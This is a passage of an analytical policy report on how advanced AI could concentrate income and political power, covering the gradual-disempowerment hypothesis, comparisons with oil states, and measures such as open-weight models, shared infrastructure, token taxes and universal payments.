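None of these studies can attribute a specific number of lost jobs to AI. Comparing firms that use AI with those that don't fails to isolate its effect, because a company that expects to grow may buy AI and hire people for the same reason. AI could also lower wages in occupations that haven't adopted it, if displaced workers crowd into them, as they do in Athey and Scott Morton's model. Researchers would learn most from cases in which something unrelated to a firm's prospects, such as a delayed software release, determined when it got AI.

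### If capital no longer needs workers

All this evidence concerns an economy where most people still earn their living from work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask what would happen if AI and robots could do all the work.

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because owners of capital can reinvest their returns. Many economists objected that capital needs workers. A farm with ten tractors and ten drivers gets almost nothing from an eleventh tractor, so as owners accumulate machines, the return on each one falls and drivers can demand higher pay. Trammell and Patel accept this objection for the past but argue that if tractors drive themselves, an eleventh is as useful as the tenth, and owners can keep adding tractors without paying drivers more. Differences in wealth would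 then turn directly into differences in income.

In a hypothetical example, one family has $10 million and another has $100,000, and both earn 6% a year. The richer family spends a third of its return and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows by 4% a year and reaches about $71 million after 50 years. The other family needs its whole $6,000 return to live on, so its wealth stays at $100,000. Today that family would earn far more than $6,000 in wages, but in a fully automated economy it would have no wages.

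How unequal incomes would be depends on who owns the capital. If everybody owned the same amount, incomes could be equal even with a labour share of zero. Ownership is now very unequal. According to the Federal Reserve's distributional accounts for 2025, the richest 10% of American households own about 87% of shares and mutual funds held outside workplace pensions, the richest 1% own about half, and the poorer half own about 1%. Counting pensions would make the distribution somewhat less unequal. Ownership of AI companies can be even more concentrated. After Anthropic's share sale, its founders and employees held stakes worth about $82 million each on average.

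Suppose the top tenth of households receives 30% of all wages and 70% of all income from capital. If the labour share is 60%, this group gets 46% of national income. If the labour share falls to 20%, it gets 62%, even though nobody's share of wages or of capital income has changed.

Other economists question different steps of the argument. William Nordhaus, whom Athey and Scott Morton quote, found that labour's share could shrink to crumbs, but that these would be "really small pieces of the increasingly huge mountains of cake". Workers could become relatively poorer and still live much better than today. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) also argues that workers are not doomed if AI takes over their jobs. Athey and Scott Morton reply that rising incomes help workers only if they can afford what capital produces, and they may not be able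 to if a few suppliers keep prices high. Trammell and Patel's claim is mainly about inequality, so it could be right even if Nordhaus is right about living standards.

A more direct objection is that people may remain necessary for some work. In Jackson and Kanik's model, nurses and teachers keep a fixed share of output however productive AI becomes, because AI never replaces them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the effect on workers depends on the kind of AI that companies build. Of the five kinds of technological change they distinguish, only technology that creates new tasks for human experts is unambiguously good for workers. They think companies invest too little in it, partly because of misplaced incentives and a widespread belief in automation for its own sake.

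The dispute is therefore about whether machines will one day do everything people can, including any new tasks that appear, at lower cost. If they will, Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows fairly directly, unless ownership spreads or governments redistribute. If some valuable work still needs people, wages can keep rising with output, although the table of Jackson and Kanik's workers shows how badly one group can do in the meantime. The employment data of 2026 can't settle the question, because it covers an early stage in which AI replaces some tasks in some occupations.

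### Consumers and poorer countries

Buyers already seem to be getting a lot of value from AI. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had been worth about $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid. In their survey, people wanted an average of $98 to give it up for a month, and the researchers multiplied this by 82 million users and 12 months. AI companies' American revenue from these products was only about $7 billion.

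The $97 billion is a rough figure because people find it hard to put a price on something they get free. The low prices may not last, because investors have been covering the developers' losses. Still, the comparison looks much more like the competitive market in the accounting example than like the monopoly. But it covers only people who use chatbots themselves, so it doesn't show whether banks or shops that save money with AI pass the savings on to customers.

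The accounting example works differently for poorer countries because the buyer is often abroad. Suppose the $100 task is a call-centre job in Manila for an American company. Even if AI suppliers compete fiercely, the $80 saving goes to the American buyer and the Philippines loses $40. Athey and Scott Morton warn that AI could shrink trade in services such as outsourced call centres, and that when the whole world adopts AI, the prices of exports that depend on cheap labour may fall. A country that stops doing such work may also lose skills that are hard to rebuild, making it more dependent on foreign suppliers later.

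The gains are clearest where AI does work that nobody was doing. If a rural clinic would pay up to $50 for a specialist to read a scan and the nearest specialist charges $100, the scan goes unread. If AI can read it for $20, the clinic gains $30 and no one loses a job. Even if a foreign monopolist charges $45, the clinic gains $5. Cases like this underlie the forecast in the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The forecast depends on governments quickly improving electricity, internet connections, skills and public institutions.

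## Judging whether governments would still answer to citizens

A government that builds schools and power lines usually gets something back, because educated people with reliable electricity produce more and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work, that return would shrink. Some researchers fear that governments would then gradually stop caring what their citizens want, without a coup or any AI system disobeying its instructions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this hypothesis in detail.

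### The argument, step by step

Applied to government, their argument has five steps:

1. States depend on people, who do the work, pay the taxes, and staff the offices, courts, police and army.
2. That dependence gives rulers a reason to treat people well, on top of whatever elections require.
3. AI can increasingly supply the work, the revenue and the staff.
4. Rulers then have less reason to listen, and taking away people's rights costs them less.
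5. People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time, and each loss makes the others harder to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes, labour and soldiers helped to make states more responsive. This first step of the argument is hard to dispute, because even a dictator needs people willing to work for the security services.

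The second step matters much more. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that governments' dependence on citizens may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, but they admit that the importance of this dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

The third step doesn't follow automatically from better technology, at least for revenue. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses an economic model to show that automation can leave a government short of money if it taxes wages more heavily than capital. Suppose a country has a national income of $100 billion, of which $60 billion is wages, and taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. It collects $24 billion. If AI then raises national income to $120 billion while the labour share falls to 40%, revenue rises by only 5%, to $25.2 billion, and wages still provide 57% of it. Unless this government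 taxes capital more heavily, it will depend on workers for longer than the economy does.

A country that imports its AI may never be able to tax the suppliers' profits. Its government could lose tax revenue from workers without finding a replacement. That would make the government poorer and perhaps more dependent on foreign suppliers, but it would still rely on its taxpayers for revenue.

Governments might take the fourth step without wanting to weaken anyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect that states will fall behind their rivals in defence and economic growth if they keep people in jobs that AI does better. AI systems also don't take bribes or build a following of their own, provided somebody controls them properly.

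In the fifth step, Kulveit and colleagues reply that voters who use the state to protect themselves from the economy would only move the problem to the state. If people lose their wages and the state supports them from taxes on AI, they depend on a state that no longer needs their money. Companies can also spend some of their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising, which makes laws against automation less likely.

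Culture could change in a similar way. *AI's Political Impact* warns that citizens, journalists and civil servants who draft with the same chatbots may drift towards the positions those chatbots present as normal. In experiments, groups that wrote with a shared model produced less varied text. These effects were short-term, and nobody has shown that they make society more uniform.

### Losing influence while getting richer

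Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what happens. Elections continue, but ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or they live under rules they can't understand, in a state that treats them mainly as a nuisance.

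Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, described to 80,000 Hours a scenario that resembles the relative form. Nobody has a job, and candidates compete by offering better state payments. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and people accept this because they are getting richer. Hadshar wouldn't expect such an extreme outcome if AI stopped improving now. Her scenario requires AI that can do nearly all the work people do, which would leave most people with no labor to withhold.

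*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Dependence on AI alone does not meet that standard. For example, if a government runs its benefits on a model but could rebuild a human-run service in two years, its citizens are not permanently disempowered.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) predicts that control will pass quietly to automated administration while the formal rulers stay in place. It cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which it argues shielded the cabinet from complaints until the scale of the harm forced a royal commission. But ministers knew of the complaints and kept relying on income averaging for three more years, so the case is better evidence of weak accountability than of software taking over from ministers.

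### When a concession is worth making

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democratisation as the result of a bargain. Rulers share money or power when refusing would leave them worse off, usually because people can threaten to revolt or stop work.

Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year, and workers demand something that would cost its rulers $20 billion. If a strike can stop 60% of output, giving in is cheaper than losing $60 billion. If AI has taken over most of the work and a strike can stop only 5% of output, the rulers refuse, because refusing costs them $5 billion and agreeing costs $20 billion.

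More generally, rulers who care only about money will concede if

p × s × (1 − a) > c,

where p is the probability that the strike goes ahead, s is the share of output it could stop without AI, a is the share of the strikers' work that AI can take over, and c is the cost of the concession as a share of output. With s at 60%, c at 20% and a strike that is certain to happen, rulers stop conceding when AI can take over two thirds of the work. If surveillance and arrests cut the chance of a strike to one half, they stop at one third. A government that is good at preventing strikes therefore needs much less automation before it can ignore its workers.

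Economic growth has the opposite effect. If AI raises output to $500 billion, a strike that stops 5% of it costs $25 billion, so the $20 billion concession is worth making again. Workers would get what they originally asked for, but it would be only 4% of output. Their living standards could be maintained while their share of the economy fell sharply, as in the relative form of disempowerment.

Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why people demand votes as well as money. Strikes and revolts are hard to organise, so the threat comes and goes. If workers can seriously threaten their rulers only one year in four, the rulers can promise $20 billion every year and pay only in that one. The right to vote is harder to take back than a promise of money, so granting it makes future payments more believable. On this account, people who already have the vote when AI weakens their bargaining position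 are much better off than people who still have to win it.

### What the bargain leaves out

The formula assumes that rulers fear nothing except lost output. Governments also face pressures that have little to do with how much their citizens produce:

- Voters can remove a government without stopping any production. Retired people do no paid work, but politicians in most democracies are very careful about cutting their pensions.
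- Courts can order a government to pay. Robodebt's victims had hardly any economic leverage, and they still won compensation through a class action, although it took years.
- Soldiers and police can refuse orders, especially orders to harm people like their own families. Autonomous weapons would weaken this check. A supplier might refuse as well, as Anthropic did over lethal autonomous warfare, but a government can look for another supplier.
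- Businesses need customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so many companies would suffer if the public had no money. Companies that sell computing power or weapons to other companies and to states would suffer less.
- Officials may believe that people matter whether or not they are useful. Many countries support severely disabled people who will never work, and no strike forced them to.

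These pressures are real, but most of them have operated only in societies that needed their people. Retired voters, for instance, live among workers who pay for pensions and expect to receive them later, and nobody has seen a democracy in which almost every voter was in a pensioner's position.

### Oil states as a test

The closest existing comparison is a rentier state, which gets most of its money from resources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), argues that AI could push ordinary countries in the same direction, with governments relying on taxes from AI companies and gaining nothing by educating people. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

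Some oil states treat their people much better than others. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that some rulers faced a credible threat of revolt, which gave them a reason to build a welfare state. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would have the same effect with advanced AI, because surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless, and a ruler who gives in can always return to repression.

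Researchers disagree about whether oil also makes countries less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) found no sign of a resource curse in data going back to 1800, using methods that allow for lasting differences between countries, such as culture or geography. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that this is right only up to the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate when only larger producers were counted as oil countries.

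Haber and Menaldo also pointed out that most of 53 resource-reliant countries became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross reply that this can't settle the question without a comparison group. Countries without oil made much more progress over the same period.

The change in the 1970s probably happened because oil money began to reach rulers directly, which matters for AI. Until then, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, blame much of the continuing disagreement about the resource curse on poor data about government revenue. With better data, they find a large curse and link it to what governments collect rather than to resource income as such.

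AI profits now go mainly to private companies, as oil profits did before 1970. If the comparison holds, a rich AI industry is less of a warning sign than a government that depends on one for revenue. But the comparison probably understates the risk in the United States, where the companies are domestic and can use their money to influence the government that regulates them.

Most of this research finds that oil helps autocracies survive, but much less of it finds that oil destroys established democracies. Ross's review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. *Resource windfalls, political regimes*, by Caselli and Tesei, finds that sudden resource income has significant political consequences in autocracies but no effect on the political system in democracies. *Oil discoveries and democracy*,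 by Masi and Ricciuti, compares 12 countries that found oil with similar countries that didn't. Democracy suffered in the long run in most of the 12, but not where it had been strong before the discovery.

Norway is the best-known example of a democracy that found oil and stayed democratic. It had been stable for decades, with a capable civil service and little corruption, and it put the money into a fund that *The Intelligence Curse* valued at over $300,000 per person. Its success in coping with a great deal of resource money is encouraging for countries with similar institutions. But it doesn't show how a government would treat citizens whose work it didn't need, because oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work and serve in its army.

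Oil can also make people better off while weakening their political voice. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) found that major resource discoveries since 1950 raised incomes and education and reduced infant mortality, but harmed democratic institutions. This loss of influence may not be permanent. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* followed 36 countries past their peak in oil production and found that democracy scores were about nine percentage points above trend 15 years later. However, Drago and Laine could reply that these countries recovered because their oil was running out, and that AI would not run out.

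### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with feedback loops that all make matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and he expects countries to go different ways. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

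Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say far more about the pressures towards automation than about resistance to it. They do consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process, but argue that any country that held back would lose out to its competitors and that AI-assisted policing would make protest harder. Jedlička's critique doesn't show that the resisters would win. He predicts serious conflict, possibly with abrupt changes of direction. If the bargaining formula is roughly right, resistance has the best chance early, when a strike can still do damage.

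Hall (2026), in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, thinks resistance in the United States hasn't really begun. In a poll from the spring of 2026, at most 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue. He predicts a populist backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI. He admits the figure is arbitrary, but past elections suggest that each extra point of unemployment costs the president's party about one point of the vote, and a two-point loss would have reversed the 2024 result. People also change their votes when friends or neighbours lose their jobs, so the backlash could extend well beyond the unemployed. If Hall is right, workers could gain political attention just as employers stop needing them.

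Hall is sceptical of the redistribution AI companies have proposed. He argues that major social contracts in American history came out of political conflict, not from offers by the powerful. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikers and populist rivals threatened something more radical. The companies' proposals lack an organised group that could enforce them, and the public may reject terms written by the businesses that caused the disruption.

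Carvalho (2025) is more pessimistic in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He argues that advanced economies built welfare states to head off socialist revolutions, and that elites who no longer needed workers would have no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as part of an unlikely but catastrophic scenario.

Hall and Carvalho make a good case against relying on goodwill. Their reasoning applies less well to payments that voters control. If most of the electorate lived on such a payment, a party that proposed to cut it would struggle to win a fair election.

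*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues more generally that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the protection against disempowerment has to be political. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. This is a strong reply to the strike example, because an elected government that refuses a popular demand can lose office even if a strike would do it no harm. But the reply assumes fair elections. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers, officials and judges to cooperate, and at present these are people who can refuse.

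Drago and Laine accept that institutions and culture can resist economic incentives, but they think incentives usually win in the long run. In one of their examples, from ancient warfare, bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large parts of the population, and power became less concentrated. The example makes it plausible that technology shapes politics over centuries, but we can infer little from it about whether a modern constitution would hold for 20 or 50 years, which is long enough for voters to change a great deal.

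### Watching citizens and watching governments

*AI's Political Impact* cites an index by the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, which found that at least 75 countries were using AI surveillance in 2019. The number is probably higher now. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import technologies such as facial recognition, especially after unrest, and these technologies then suppress later unrest. In the bargaining formula, this lowers p, the chance that a strike or protest goes ahead, even if AI hasn't replaced any workers.

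People may also protest less simply because they know cameras could identify them. The World Bank treats the size of this effect in poorer countries as an open question.

A government can buy a system for one purpose and then use it for another. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Israel used phone-tracking technology developed for counterterrorism to trace people's contacts. Israelis challenged this in court, which would have been much harder in a country without independent judges.

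AI can also help citizens check on officials. DOZORRO, a project run by the Ukrainian branch of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, uses machine learning to find suspicious public tenders and sends complaints to regulators and the police. It has reviewed thousands of risky tenders since 2017 and, according to the World Bank, has helped save billions of dollars. The project needs open procurement records and authorities that act on complaints.

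The World Bank concludes that AI is more likely to strengthen accountability where the rule of law is strong and civil society is active, and more likely to strengthen authoritarian tendencies where institutions are weak. Studies of oil similarly found that its effect depended heavily on what a country was like beforehand. But AI could also weaken the institutions themselves. For example, when fake videos are common, an official can dismiss a genuine recording of a bribe as fabricated.

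### Evidence to look for before full automation

The hypothesis concerns a future in which states hardly need people, but it makes predictions that an assessor could check much earlier.

| What to observe | Would support the hypothesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| State revenue | Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on workers, and public services or rights then shrink | Revenue shifts in the same way, but voters still get what they ask for |
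| Schools and training | Governments cut spending most where AI has replaced the most work | Spending holds up in those places |
| Job losses | Displaced workers organise but win little | Their pressure leads to laws that survive a change of government |
| Strikes | Concessions become smaller in automated industries | Concessions stay as large as elsewhere |
| AI-assisted government | Officials can no longer explain or reverse what the systems produce | Courts and officials regularly overturn it |
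| Surveillance | Police use new systems against peaceful protesters, and courts allow it | Courts or legislatures stop them |

Drago and Laine suggest watching the first of these, the source of a government's money. In 2022 corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whereas Saudi Arabia got 75% of its revenue from oil. They say the intelligence curse will be taking hold when ordinary countries' revenue looks more like that of Saudi Arabia or Norway. But Norway is a thriving democracy, so this test can't be sufficient by itself.

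Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the labour share, AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These measures help show how much the economy and the state still need people, though laws can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. Only their further proposal, to measure how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, could show whether governments have stopped responding to citizens.

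A more direct test would compare groups of citizens. Suppose a government used to adopt 40% of the policies that office clerks wanted and 40% of those that nurses wanted. AI then takes over much of the clerks' work, and the figures fall to 30% for clerks and 39% for nurses. A general decline in democracy would not explain why clerks lost so much more. If the clerks' figure instead rose to 45% because they had organised, that would match Hall's and Jedlička's predictions.

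Finding no change halfway through automation would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis. In the strike example, rulers still make the $20 billion concession when AI can take over half the strikers' work, and refuse it once AI can take over more than two thirds. An assessor who counted concessions at the halfway point would see no change, even though the largest concession workers could force would already have fallen from $60 billion to $30 billion. It would therefore be better to track how much people can win than how often they win.

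## Choosing measures that spread control or income

A government that saw its citizens losing leverage would do well to act while they still had some. The measures open to it change five different things:

- the number of suppliers, through merger control or open-weight models
- the power to leave a supplier, through rules that make switching cheaper
- public ownership, either of shared infrastructure or of stakes in companies
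- citizens' income, through taxes and payments
- citizens' bargaining power, through computing power or data that companies need and citizens can withhold

A cash transfer can raise incomes without changing who has control. Suppose Lorvia, the invented country whose tax agency uses a foreign company's model, taxes that company and pays every citizen $500 a year. Citizens have more money, but the model still freezes the same refunds and the company can still withdraw it with 30 days' notice. A rule that made the model easier to replace would give the agency more power over the company without raising anyone's income.

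### More suppliers and easier exits

Merger control lets a competition authority block a takeover, or attach conditions to it, before the companies combine. It works best against mergers within one layer, such as the hypothetical merger of Google and Microsoft, because these raise the concentration index. If a cloud company buys a model developer, the index stays the same in both layers. The authority has to show that the merged company would favour its own model or charge rival developers more for computing power, which is much harder. Merger control does nothing about companies that simply grow, as the five hyperscalers have done.

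Interoperability means products from different suppliers work together. Data portability means customers can take their records with them in a usable form. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 12, 2027.

Such rules could help Lorvia's tax agency a great deal. It needs nine months to replace its model, so a withdrawal would leave about 480,000 refund claims unchecked. If a standard request format and portable records cut that time to two months, only 60,000 would go unchecked.

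However, a portability law transfers files but not the staff's knowledge of where the old model goes wrong or a regulator's approval of that model. The agency would have to rehearse a switch to find out whether two months is realistic. More suppliers also don't guarantee more varied decisions. In the simulated freight market, AI agents from three developers all preferred the same carrier. These measures mainly protect the institutions that buy AI, so the people those institutions judge still need rights of appeal.

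### Open-weight models and the security objection

Open-weight models add competitors to the market, and their developers can't withdraw or alter a copy that a customer is already running. These models trail the best closed models by roughly three to ten months, depending on the measure, which is close enough for many uses.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that openness alone spreads power. The best closed models may stay ahead, and it takes capital to profit from an open one. A hospital and a hyperscaler can download the same model, but only the hyperscaler has the chips to sell it to a million customers. This is a good argument about who profits, but it matters less for control, because the hospital can still switch to the open model if its supplier raises prices.

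The security objection to open weights is more serious. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published. Anyone can then strip out the safeguards or train the model further on dangerous material, such as virology papers. The developer can't watch for misuse as it can when customers use its own servers, and later improvements may give the model abilities that testers never saw. The paper accepts that open weights have clear benefits, including for safety research. It would withhold only models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and it calls for independent testing before release where a developer suspects such abilities.

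That seems the right place to draw the line, but it will be hard to maintain because the same general-purpose model may both summarise loan applications and help with a cyberattack. Withholding the model also helps only until other developers catch up and publish, probably within months.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees raised a different concern, about American companies using Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes their report, which lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. The models are cheap, adaptable and good, but the chairs consider using them a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build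 up American open models.

A Chinese developer can't switch off a model that runs on an American company's servers, so this dependence is weaker than relying on a foreign cloud service. The remaining risks are hidden flaws and reliance on the developer for the next version. The chairs' proposed ban is fairly narrow, and there is a good case for it in a power station's control room. A general ban would have much bigger downsides, because the best open-weight model is Chinese and closed suppliers would face weaker competition without it. Hendrycks's objection would also apply to the chairs' other proposal, since terrorists can misuse an American open model as easily as a Chinese one.

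### India's shared payment network

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) shows how public infrastructure can support private competition. The National Payments Corporation of India, a not-for-profit company owned by banks, runs the shared network, often called the rails. Private companies build the apps. A payment works as follows:

1. The customer scans a shop's code with any UPI app and approves the amount.
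2. The app passes the request to the shared network through a partner bank.
3. The network tells the customer's bank to take the money and the shop's bank to add it.

The customer and the shopkeeper can use different apps and banks. A new app can therefore reach every shop on its first day, and a customer who switches apps can still pay the same people. In a closed system, each company would have to sign up its own shops.

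*AI's Political Impact*, the World Bank chapter, presents UPI as a way to prevent lock-in and reports that it carried about 70% of India's digital payments by number in the 2023–24 financial year. IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026), using central bank data, puts its share of all payment transactions at 86.7% in the first half of 2026. The two percentages may not count exactly the same payments, but UPI has clearly grown. It handled over 12 billion transactions in December 2023 and 24.72 billion, worth 31.13 trillion rupees, in November 2026, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026).

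UPI's share by value was only 9.6% in the first half of 2026, because its average payment was small, at 1,297 rupees. A separate system for large transfers carried 68.3% of the value. UPI has succeeded in everyday payments, where lock-in would affect the most people.

India's open payment network, UPI, hasn't produced an evenly divided market for apps. In 2024, PhonePe and Google Pay together handled more than 80% of UPI transactions, which puts the concentration index for apps above 3,200 however they split that share. But users can easily switch to another app, so these companies have less power than cloud computing companies would in an equally concentrated market. The shared network also concentrates control in its operator, which sets the rules for every app, and a network failure could stop most of the country's payments.

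A government could copy the design by requiring its agencies' applications to connect to AI models through one public standard, so that an agency could swap models without rebuilding everything else. But passing on a short payment message costs almost nothing, whereas every answer from a large model uses expensive chips. A public standard would make suppliers easier to replace, but it wouldn't provide the computing power.

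### The case for and against national self-sufficiency

Some governments also want their own computing power, models and chip factories. *AI's Political Impact* argues that this pursuit of "AI sovereignty" can become a development trap, for three reasons.

Attempts at self-sufficiency often fail because a national data centre still needs foreign chips and software, and a new chip industry can't match the scale of established ones. They also commit the government to unpopular building projects. Residents have opposed data centres in Brazil, Mexico and the Malaysian state of Johor. A company that meets such opposition can build in another country, but a government that has promised a national AI industry has to build at home or write off the money it has spent.

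The third reason is that AI is cheaper at scale, so every country that builds a separate system shrinks the shared market and makes the next national system more expensive. Small countries suffer most, while the big suppliers can still sell to all of them. The World Bank recommends a middle path of several suppliers in each layer, open-weight models, common standards and joint bargaining with other countries.

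Supporters of self-sufficiency can reply that its extra cost in a normal year buys insurance. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that Western chip factories would cost more than Taiwanese ones, but want governments to subsidise them because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply. The World Bank concedes that such measures are rational for a country that wants to reduce its dependence, and that they may help it move into more valuable work.

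Whether the insurance is worth its price depends on the risk and the alternatives. Suppose losing its foreign AI services would cost Lorvia $2 billion. A national system that prevented the entire loss would cost an extra $50 million a year, so it beats doing nothing if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 2.5%. If a second foreign supplier would cost only $10 million a year and prevent 80% of the loss, the national system is the better choice only when that chance is above 10%. These figures are invented, but they show why a middle path between dependence and self-sufficiency suits most countries. Self-sufficiency makes more sense for a large country, or for one whose foreign suppliers would probably all cut it off together.

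### Taxing tokens or capital

Taxes can redistribute the gains from AI without changing who supplies it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a percentage added to the price of the pieces of text (tokens) that a language model processes. At 10%, a developer that bills $1 pays the government 10 cents.

The country where people use the model would collect the money, even if the model runs elsewhere, which would help countries that import AI and can't tax foreign suppliers' profits. To prevent cheating, cloud companies would check developers' token counts, apply a standard rate if the check failed, and inspect the system itself as a last resort. But a cloud company that also owns the model would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues list models that users run on their own machines as an unsolved problem.

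The tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. A person's chatbot subscription would be taxed, but an accounting firm's AI system wouldn't, even if it had replaced half the staff. The tax would therefore miss much of the automation that motivates it.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) is the most useful survey comparing such measures. In its model, production needs physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and instructions, which can come from people or AI software. The scarcest input earns the most. For example, a delivery company with 100 robots gains a lot from another robot but nothing from another copy of the software that steers them.

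With partial automation, some essential tasks still need people. People are scarce, so they keep a stable share of income, while the share going to AI software, which is abundant, falls towards zero. With full automation, software can do everything and hardware becomes scarce, so the owners of computers and robots eventually receive nearly all income.

| Measure | Long-run effect with partial automation | Long-run effect with full automation | Who owns the capital |
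|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax paid out to everyone | Fades as software's share of income shrinks | Fades for the same reason | The same people as before |
| Capital tax paid out to everyone | Narrows income gaps, though pay gaps remain | Narrows income gaps by an amount that depends on the tax rate | The same people as before |
| Consumption tax paid out to everyone | Narrows gaps less than a capital tax | Narrows gaps less, and misses resources that AI systems use themselves | The same people as before |
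| Capital shares for every citizen | Narrows gaps in income and ownership | Largely determines how equal incomes are | All citizens, in part |

A token tax may reduce inequality faster at first, because ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. Growiec and colleagues leave market power out of their model. If a few developers can keep their prices high, software's share of income will shrink more slowly and the tax will keep its value for longer.

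Capital taxes have the opposite problem. They fall on the right income, but without agreement between countries, a high tax sends investment abroad. Growiec and his co-authors mention two ways around this. Governments could tax land and energy, which data centres need, although natural resources account for less than 5% of income today. Or they could sell permits to build computers and robots and share the proceeds. A company would have to buy the permit before it built anything, so the charge would be harder to avoid.

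### Could a government afford a universal payment?

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how AI could affect the US federal budget over 30 years. Official forecasts have federal debt rising from 101% to 175% of GDP in that time. In the paper's mildest scenario, AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, everyone's income rises in proportion, and debt reaches 136% of GDP. If the same gains go only to the richest fifth, who pay higher tax rates, debt reaches 126%. Debt is about the same in a third scenario, which adds job losses for 2% of workers.

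In the fourth scenario, productivity growth rises by one percentage point, 6% of workers lose their jobs permanently, and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital. The economy ends up 35% larger than it would have been without AI, compared with 16% in the other scenarios. Yet debt is again about 126% of GDP, because the government collects only about 15% of capital income in tax, compared with 25.9% of the top fifth's income overall. If it taxed the extra capital income at 25.9%, debt would be 81% of GDP. Faster growth therefore improves public finances much less if the gains go to lightly taxed capital.

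A universal payment would be far larger than any of these gains. Giving every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for one person, would cost over $5 trillion. That is almost as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. If Americans spent $100 billion a year on AI for personal use, a 10% token tax would raise $10 billion, or 0.2% of the payment's cost.

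If automation is only partial, targeted help looks like better value. Dynan and colleagues discuss wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take one that pays less. An American programme for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, usually up to a total of $10,000. An accountant whose pay fell from $50,000 to $30,000 would have reached that limit after one year. Research found that eligible workers had higher employment and earnings in the short run, but the programme has taken no new workers since 2022.

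Wage insurance only works if there are new jobs to take. The more work AI takes over permanently, the stronger the case for a universal payment, and the less it matters if the payment leads some people to work less. But even the fourth scenario is far from full automation, so its budget figures can't show what a government could afford if hardly anyone worked.

### Owning a share instead of receiving a payment

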